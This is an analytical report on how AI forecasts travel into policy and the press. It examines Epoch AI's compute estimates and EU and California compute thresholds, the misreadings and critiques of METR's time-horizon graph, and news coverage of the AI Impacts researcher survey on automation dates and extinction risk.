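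The Joint Research Centre states that the experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The studies were not published until October, so officials received the advice before the public could read it. Some of the guidelines resemble the study by Erben and colleagues, who wanted regulators to require two estimates from each developer, one based on hardware and one on the model's design. They also mentioned a margin of error as one way to allow for imprecision. The guidelines require only one estimate, by either method, and allow an error of 30%. However, these methods were already standard, so the resemblance does not show that the study influenced the guidelines. The guidelines left the 10^25 threshold in place, since changing it requires a separate legal act.

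The paper also recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by other models), since the same data can be reused to train many models. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which officials must apply as written, because its explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

The arrangement favors accuracy, because someone who helped produce an estimate knows its weaknesses. Erben and colleagues openly acknowledge that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, and that they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. But the arrangement also makes independent checking less likely, because the same organization collects the data, makes the forecasts and helps regulators interpret them. Epoch's clients include both the EU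 AI Office and large AI companies, and a higher threshold would free some developers from duties. These ties are a reason to check the study's argument but not to dismiss it, since its stated reasons concern the regulator's capacity. The Joint Research Centre's editors present the recommendations as the opinions of Erben and colleagues, not the Commission's position.

### Official reports that use Epoch's data

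There is less pressure to choose a single number in a government report than in a law, so reports can keep a range of estimates, though some do this better than others.

Ahead of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The paper drew on Epoch's research to explain recent progress by growth in compute and data and by better algorithms, and it also discussed bottlenecks that might slow progress. The International Energy Agency used Epoch's data on AI models in its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*. The agency's own projections of data center electricity use cover four cases, with annual demand in 2035 ranging from about 700 to about 1,700 terawatt-hours depending on the assumptions.

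A Federal Reserve staff note of October 2025 used Epoch's data to estimate that the US had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of worldwide capacity. If American computing clusters are easier to find than Chinese ones, for example, the true US share is lower. Quoting the 74% without mentioning the coverage presents a partial sample as a worldwide count. The figure also describes the present, so using it in a forecast means assuming that the shares will last.

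The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs on behalf of some 30 governments, used Epoch's growth trends in its interim edition of May 2024. It projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. This forecast can now be compared with what happened. The report gives the forecast's condition, date and range, at least one of which most retellings omit.

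The highest estimate at the end of 2026 is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, gives Epoch's figure as about 940 septillion calculations, or 9.4 × 10^26. That is about 19 times the figure for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in Epoch's data at 5 × 10^25, and well short of the projected 40 times. Compared with GPT-4, also from 2023, the increase is about 47-fold, and the projection looks right. "The most compute-intensive models" most naturally means the largest, so the projection was probably too high, but not by much given the errors in the estimates. Even if Epoch rated its GPT-6 Astra figure "confident", its best grade, the 90% interval would run from about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27, and the top of that interval is 56 times Gemini Ultra's figure.

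From either starting point, the highest estimate has grown about threefold a year since 2023, slower than the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch reported in 2024. The slowdown could be real, or it could result from a gap in the data. Our World in Data's post keeps the important caveat that about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. However, it gives the GPT-6 Astra estimate without an interval.

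### From Epoch to the AI Index to policymakers

Stanford's AI Index gets its training compute figures from Epoch, and its 2025 edition shows how a reported growth rate can change before it reaches officials.

Epoch's estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year implies a doubling time of 5.2 to 6 months. The 2025 AI Index restated the trend as a doubling "approximately every five months" for notable models, which is slightly faster than Epoch's range. The list of main findings at the front of the report states that training compute "doubles every five months", without "approximately" or the limit to notable models. Stanford condenses the Index into a policy summary for officials, so a reader of that summary is at least two steps from Epoch's data.

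Nobody in this chain made a serious mistake, but the small differences compound when someone extends the trend:

growth over n months = 2^(n / doubling time)

| Version of the trend | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, "roughly every six months" | 4.0-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Our World in Data, 4.3-fold a year | 4.3-fold | about 1,470-fold |
| Epoch AI, 4.4-fold a year | 4.4-fold | about 1,650-fold |
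| AI Index, "every five months" | 5.3-fold | 4,096-fold |

An official using the AI Index version would expect four times as much growth over five years as one using Epoch's own rounded version. Both could cite Epoch, because the AI Index credits Epoch as the source.

### What a fixed threshold loses

A forecast of growing compute implies that any fixed threshold will become outdated. If the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year, their size relative to a fixed threshold increases tenfold every ln 10 / ln g years. This takes 17 months at fivefold annual growth, 20 months at fourfold and 25 months at threefold. By the estimate above, GPT-6 Astra used 94 times the compute of the EU threshold and more than nine times that of the California one. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would therefore have kept it current for only about two more years,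 even at the slowest of these growth rates.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps rising. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data to project that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both ranges are 90% intervals). Each year adds more new models than the year before, because the largest training runs keep growing and cheaper hardware lets more developers reach the threshold. Epoch reached a similar conclusion from its own projections, and says regulators who use compute thresholds will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

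These projections are less certain than their intervals suggest. The top of Erben and colleagues' interval for August 2026 was more than six times the top of Kumar and Manning's for the end of 2028, although both groups started from Epoch's data. An official who saw only one of these forecasts would not know how much the results depend on the choice of method.

A threshold tied to the frontier would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues thought a regulator could handle. But a company could not be sure in advance whether its next model would be covered, since that would depend on its competitors' training runs. Erben and colleagues add that a leading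 company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its largest runs.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's Claude models and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish discussed the disclosure on social media and later clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN noted.

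SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold, also counts those later stages, so some of the most capable models of 2026 apparently fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still have duties under the law because its largest models may well exceed the threshold, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover its smaller models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers most of these smaller models. If the Commission had followed the advice to raise it to 10^26, it would have lost the automatic presumption for many of the models it most wanted to examine.

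If public estimates for other secretive developers are also too high, projections of how many models will exceed a threshold may be too high. Epoch's incomplete coverage lowers its counts, and nobody knows which error is larger. Anthropic's statement is hard to verify because the company gave an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each, but it comes from people who know the real numbers.

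The disclosure also led Vladimir_Nesov to lower his guess for earlier Claude models and to cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large training run, planned for January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine further, and base any restrictions on what they find. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The study for the Joint Research Centre, which Lennart Heim later co-wrote, makes much the same argument.

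The main argument for compute thresholds is practical. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can test its abilities until later. Outsiders can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the training time, without seeing the model's design. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Models trained with more compute are also more capable on average. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

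However, the connection between compute and ability has weakened. Epoch wrote in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch added that developers now get much of their improvement from other methods. One is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can inherit abilities that took a great deal of compute to create, even though its own training compute is low.

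Erben and colleagues give an example of how little compute an improvement can take. Tülu 405B is an openly published model built on a Meta model trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developers added a step that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used for Meta's model, and report that average test scores rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but a similar step aimed at a dangerous skill could matter more, and it would use too little compute to trigger any plausible compute threshold.

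The study warned that thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing the same base models and improved them with little extra compute, but it found "no signs of this occurring". Figures that Kaplan released suggest that something similar had already begun. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The similar losses show that the gains came mostly from later training, though they don't prove that the models shared a base. Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, months before the study appeared.

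The total also depends on how the law defines it. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, because combining models seems to add little new ability. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but they knew of no evidence that anyone had.

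In the forum discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried that dangerous models might soon need so little compute that developers could train them on clusters no government monitors. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that newer methods could match it with a third of that, about 10^26. His estimate supports using a compute threshold for now, but American states have set theirs at about the same level, so another round of better algorithms would put such a model below it.

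For such cases, the EU law lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. Other measures could supplement compute, but each has weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which by definition leaves out later training. Kaplan would prefer to test a finished model's abilities and how well it can evade monitoring, and to measure how much AI contributes to building the next model. These tests are more directly related to the risks that regulators care about, but most need a trained model. A regulator assessing a model before training begins would still have to ask how much compute the developer plans to use.

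## How METR's time-horizon graph was read on social media and in the press

The best-known measure of what AI models can do is the time-horizon graph that METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) published in March 2025. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A year later the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) titled an essay about the graph *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*.

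### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with tasks that a computer can grade, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170. Nathan Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 took between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One of METR's published tasks is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis report in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average for this task.

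METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools that the models get. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page METR updates as it tests new models, gives their average experience as about five years. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

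Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × 2^(−1.39/β), or about a quarter of h when β is 0.7. METR fits only two numbers per model, h and β, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. A model that improves on very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the improvement flattens the curve.

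A model's chance of success can differ from task to task at its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's last step is to plot the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of the paper on emptysqua.re, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings in six years, which agrees with METR's headline figure of one doubling about every seven months.

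### Claude Opus 4.5 and later figures

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing its tasks at random many times, recalculating the horizon each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to about two years of growth at one doubling every seven months.

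In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, used Opus 4.5 as an example, writing that he had no idea whether its true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's confidence intervals had usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, but they widened as the best models began to solve most of the tasks.

Later that month, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper. The table shows METR's doubling times before and after the change, with the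 yearly growth they imply.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row could hardly have changed much, since METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. The choice of tasks matters a good deal in the other rows. METR thinks the trend differs because the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

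In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the 12 hours literally. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly reached at least 16 hours. METR also gave notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the Mythos result is best read as a minimum.

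METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. In the full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that models' abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment. In one open-ended task, a model must design a new test for AI models, and METR's researchers grade the design.

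### From METR's post to newspapers and official reports

METR released the paper on 19 March 2025, with a blog post and a thread on X. Marcus and Davis report that the announcement "took off" on X. When METR added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April, the new points suggested faster growth and prompted another round of posts. The graph reached the *Financial Times*, and the scenario AI 2027 drew on it. Later that year, Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted by Witkin, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". One insider's impression is weaker evidence of reach than a count of views.

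In January 2026 the podcast AXRP devoted its 47th episode to the graph. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, discussed what METR means when it gives a model a horizon of nearly five hours. *MIT Technology Review* explained the graph to a wider audience in February. On 25 February Sky News published a report about it, which the British radio station Coast FM carried under the title *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

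In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox calls the graph a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Its use there puts it in front of officials but is not evidence that it changed policy.

The evidence of changed beliefs is better, although most of it comes from people close to METR. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it being under 15. After the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated the January update as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away, but predicted that the pace would slow. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding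 the trend. Few people have so openly connected a decision to an AI forecast, but Becker helps produce this one and knows its weaknesses far better than an ordinary reader does.

### Common readings and METR's corrections

METR's staff, its critics and a few journalists noticed some of the recorded misreadings, and the rest appear in published accounts of the graph. Nobody sampled readers at random, so these cases show that misreadings occur but not how common they are.

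The hours on METR's time-horizon graph are the time tasks take humans, but many people read them as the length of time an AI can work alone. Metavert, for example, reports that METR's data project "week-long autonomous tasks by late 2026". The human time indicates how hard a task is, and a model that completes the task usually takes a fraction of that time. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labor that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share the work.

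METR's own publicity encouraged people to misread the graph as a measure of how well AI works independently. Its blog post predicted that, in under a decade, AI agents would "independently complete a large fraction of software tasks" that take people days or weeks.

Another mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of task that people can safely delegate to AI. In *The Task Horizon*, Dror Poleg correctly labels his version of the chart with a 50% success rate, but then describes it as showing the length of work that AI "can complete reliably". A model that fails half the time is unreliable by any normal standard. It can still be useful when its work is quick to check, but Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures may take more human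 work to fix.

METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon to settle the matter. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no grading errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Readers also apply the graph to all kinds of work. Marcus and Davis quote a post predicting that, within 12 months, AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take more than an hour. METR's measurements mainly cover software and research tasks. In July 2025, the group applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for math were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, which requires working from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times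 shorter. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would fall to between three and seven minutes for visual computer use. Kwa estimated that another Claude model's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

The Sky News report contains both a misreading of the graph and its correction. Near the top, it says that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Further down, it explains the 50% success rate and quotes Becker on METR's growing nervousness about the measurements. A doubled horizon does not make a model twice as good in any general sense, as a later statistical analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), helps to show. It replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a more flexible one, and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between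 two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

With the January tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the best models crossed the easy stretch between those two releases. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may come from that stretch rather than from faster progress.

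Some retellings are too cautious. The Sky News report suggests that progress "could just as easily be slowing down", which gives the uncertainty too much weight, since METR's estimates of the doubling time had shortened for recent models on both sets of tasks. Newsroom America, summarizing a second *MIT Technology Review* article in November, states that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but reports several paragraphs later that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. It also gives the doubling time in the original graph as four months instead of seven. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

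Corrections to the numbers can also spread slowly. Two weeks after METR's correction, Thompson's essay, which aims to clear up misunderstandings of the chart, gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as more than 14 hours. That figure matches what METR announced in February, but a reader would not learn that the estimate had since fallen.

### The critics' case and METR's replies

Witkin argues that the graph is too flawed to support meaningful conclusions. His simplest objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Most have clear instructions and a correct answer that a computer can check, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and nobody else is involved. METR's researchers had scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work that the tasks often lack. On the messier half, none of the models in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should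 have been the headline result.

The figure is from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current models, but METR accepts the general point. It says that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The open-ended tasks METR added in November 2026 partly address this problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized claims about AI progress, welcomed them, according to Newsroom America.

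Witkin's more damaging argument is about how METR measured the time humans take to complete tasks. The 97 tasks that supply most of the data had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task, and METR recruited many of the participants through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for being the fastest. He argues that most people earned more by working slowly, since only one person per task could win the speed bonus. The engineers who maintained METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than the paid participants on issues from that code.

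METR concedes much of this. It says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Adjusting for this difference by dividing by 5 to 18 would reduce the revised horizon of Opus 4.5 to between 18 and 64 minutes of a maintainer's time. However, the maintainers knew the code in those issues well, so the gap is probably smaller for tasks where familiarity helps less.

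Overestimating the human times would not necessarily change the trend. If every time were five times too long, each point on the graph would move down by the same distance and the slope would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because an expert may save more time on a long task than on a short one. This would make the true growth slower. Kwa answers that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would not affect the doubling time much.

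A rough calculation supports Kwa on the long-run trend. If the shortest times are correct, the longest are five times too long, and the error grows steadily in between, then the true times span a 2,000-fold range. That is 11 doublings instead of 13.3, which raises the doubling time from seven months to about eight and a half. If the longest times are 18 times too long, the doubling time rises to about ten months. Growth would be slower in both cases, but still exponential.

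*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user's reanalysis of METR's data, reached a similar conclusion. It treated the human times as uncertain estimates, where METR had treated them as exact, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, so some of the method's flaws make models look worse. ErnestScribbler could not test the effect of METR having given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

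Models may also have memorized solutions from their training data. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the main collection. Of those, 11 had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves were public. Memorization would raise scores, but it would distort the trend only if newer models had memorized more than older ones. METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments by the time his article appeared, although Kwa's note addresses several of the same points.

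Marcus and Davis object to the graph's vertical axis. Some questions take longer to answer than others, so they argue that someone could assemble one set of questions on which GPT-4 scored 50% at 30 seconds, and another on which it scored 50% at 20 minutes. The large differences METR found between fields show that Marcus and Davis are right that the level depends on the choice of tasks. But they go too far when they conclude that the graph can't support predictions. A trend can be informative even if its level is arbitrary, and METR found similar trends in several other fields.

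Kwa still defends the long-run trend, a doubling of the time horizon every six to seven months, and the extrapolation that models will reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. He does not defend the exact horizon of any particular model. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR estimated most of the longer task times without having people attempt the tasks, so a consistent error in those estimates could create or hide a recent acceleration.

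The 2030 date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A one-month horizon is about five doublings from the revised figure for Opus 4.5. Counting from that model's release, those doublings would be complete by mid-2028 if each took 196 days, by autumn 2027 at 131 days, and by early 2027 at 89 days. Kwa also warns that it is unclear what such long horizons mean, because METR's tasks involve no collaboration and most months-long human projects do.

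In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's work. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratio fell to 33. METR did not measure either of the extrapolated horizons, which Naam estimated using Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the companies' tasks were different from METR's and much messier. The comparison is good evidence against applying the graph to everyday research work, but weaker evidence about whether the trend on METR's own tasks is right.

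### Why the graph spread and why it misled

Before METR's graph, it was hard to put GPT-2 and a model from 2025 on the same chart, because a test suited to one was useless for the other. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* credits METR with solving this problem. Readers also need no technical knowledge to understand the graph's vertical axis, since an hour's work is more familiar than a benchmark score of 62%. Early versions marked the axis with familiar tasks, such as finding a fact on the web at 11 minutes. New models kept adding points, so each major release gave people a reason to share the graph again.

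Using familiar units of time also caused much of the confusion. A five-hour horizon sounds like a five-hour shift, and the phrase doesn't indicate a failure rate or a restriction to software. Examples such as counting words made the axis look like a scale of tasks in general. Marcus and Davis point out that counting words can take a person any amount of time, depending on the passage.

The logarithmic axis made it easy to see how regular the trend was, but it also made the uncertainty look smaller. On a chart that runs from seconds to hours, an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours takes up little of the axis. Readers also can't tell from the shaded band around the trend line that METR held the human times fixed when calculating it.

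When people describe the graph, the success rate is the easiest detail to leave out, though METR could have made it more prominent. When Mythos appeared on the graph in May 2026, many alarmed posts again appeared on X. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus reminded readers that the graph looks less dramatic at an 80% success rate. He noted that METR's post had stated the 50% rate, so at least some of the people who panicked could see the caveat.

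Thomas Kwa is pessimistic about fixing this. He told *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026 that people would strip out the caveats whatever the authors did. Poleg's page fits that view, since he printed the success rate and then called the work reliable. But METR's first blog post had also dropped qualifications from the paper, and Thompson and Sky News reported caveats that METR's staff had explained to them. METR has added text below the graph on its website to answer the common misreadings, but people who see only a screenshot will not find it.

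## What news reports keep and drop from expert surveys and projections

A news report about a forecast usually has room for one number in the headline and a few more in the text, so the journalist has to choose which findings to include. This section compares news coverage of three widely reported forecasts with the original research: the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, an estimate that 47% of American jobs are at risk of automation, and Epoch AI's projection of when developers will run out of human-written text to train models on.

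### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report on the third survey, from autumn 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences the year before, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

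The survey asked about full automation in two ways. One group of respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though the dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

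Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differ. The question about all occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when society would adopt the machines, although both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption".

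The format of the question also affected the date. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for those who supplied years and 34 for those who supplied probabilities. The published date, 2047, combines both groups. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. So 2047 isn't the date a typical respondent gave, although a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), calls it a "median estimate".

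FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) included both dates without mentioning that they seem to conflict, while Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* included neither. After a journal published the survey in 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* explained the later date as "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". Some respondents may have read the question that way, but it was only about feasibility. PYMNTS also presented the survey as new and the largest to date, although its answers were about two years old and a later British survey had more responses.

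### How 5% became the headline

In January 2024, most headlines about the survey were about extinction. The survey had four questions on the subject. The general question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, randomly chosen, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

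| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 5% is the median answer to three of the four questions, so at least half of respondents to each gave 5% or more. Answers varied widely. On the general question, about one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or higher. The median for an extremely *good* outcome was 10%, twice the 5% that headlines reported, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

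The answers also contradict each other. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet the question about losing control had the higher median and a mean about three percentage points higher. Different people answered the two questions, but with samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a difference in means less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably raised the estimates.

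*New Scientist* ran the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists" (quoted in Case Western Reserve University, *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in*, 2024). This makes the median of a wide range of guesses look like an estimate that scientists share. Gizmodo's headline was similar, but its article opened by calling the 5% the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the median for the question about control was 10%.

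FOX 9 kept "at least" in its headline but dropped it from the article, which reports that almost 58% of respondents gave "a 5% chance" when they actually gave 5% or more. The most accurate headline was probably the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), which kept "or greater" and the condition that such an AI exists.

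The researchers had not encouraged these mistakes. In its launch post, AI Impacts told readers that the two automation questions "got very different answers", and the paper's abstract gives both dates. The abstract also reports that, depending on the question, some 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. That is more informative than the 5% median, which the abstract omits, but harder to fit into a headline. Gizmodo printed the researchers' warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", so a caveat can appear in an article even when the headline doesn't reflect it.

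### The critics and AI Impacts' reply

Some researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

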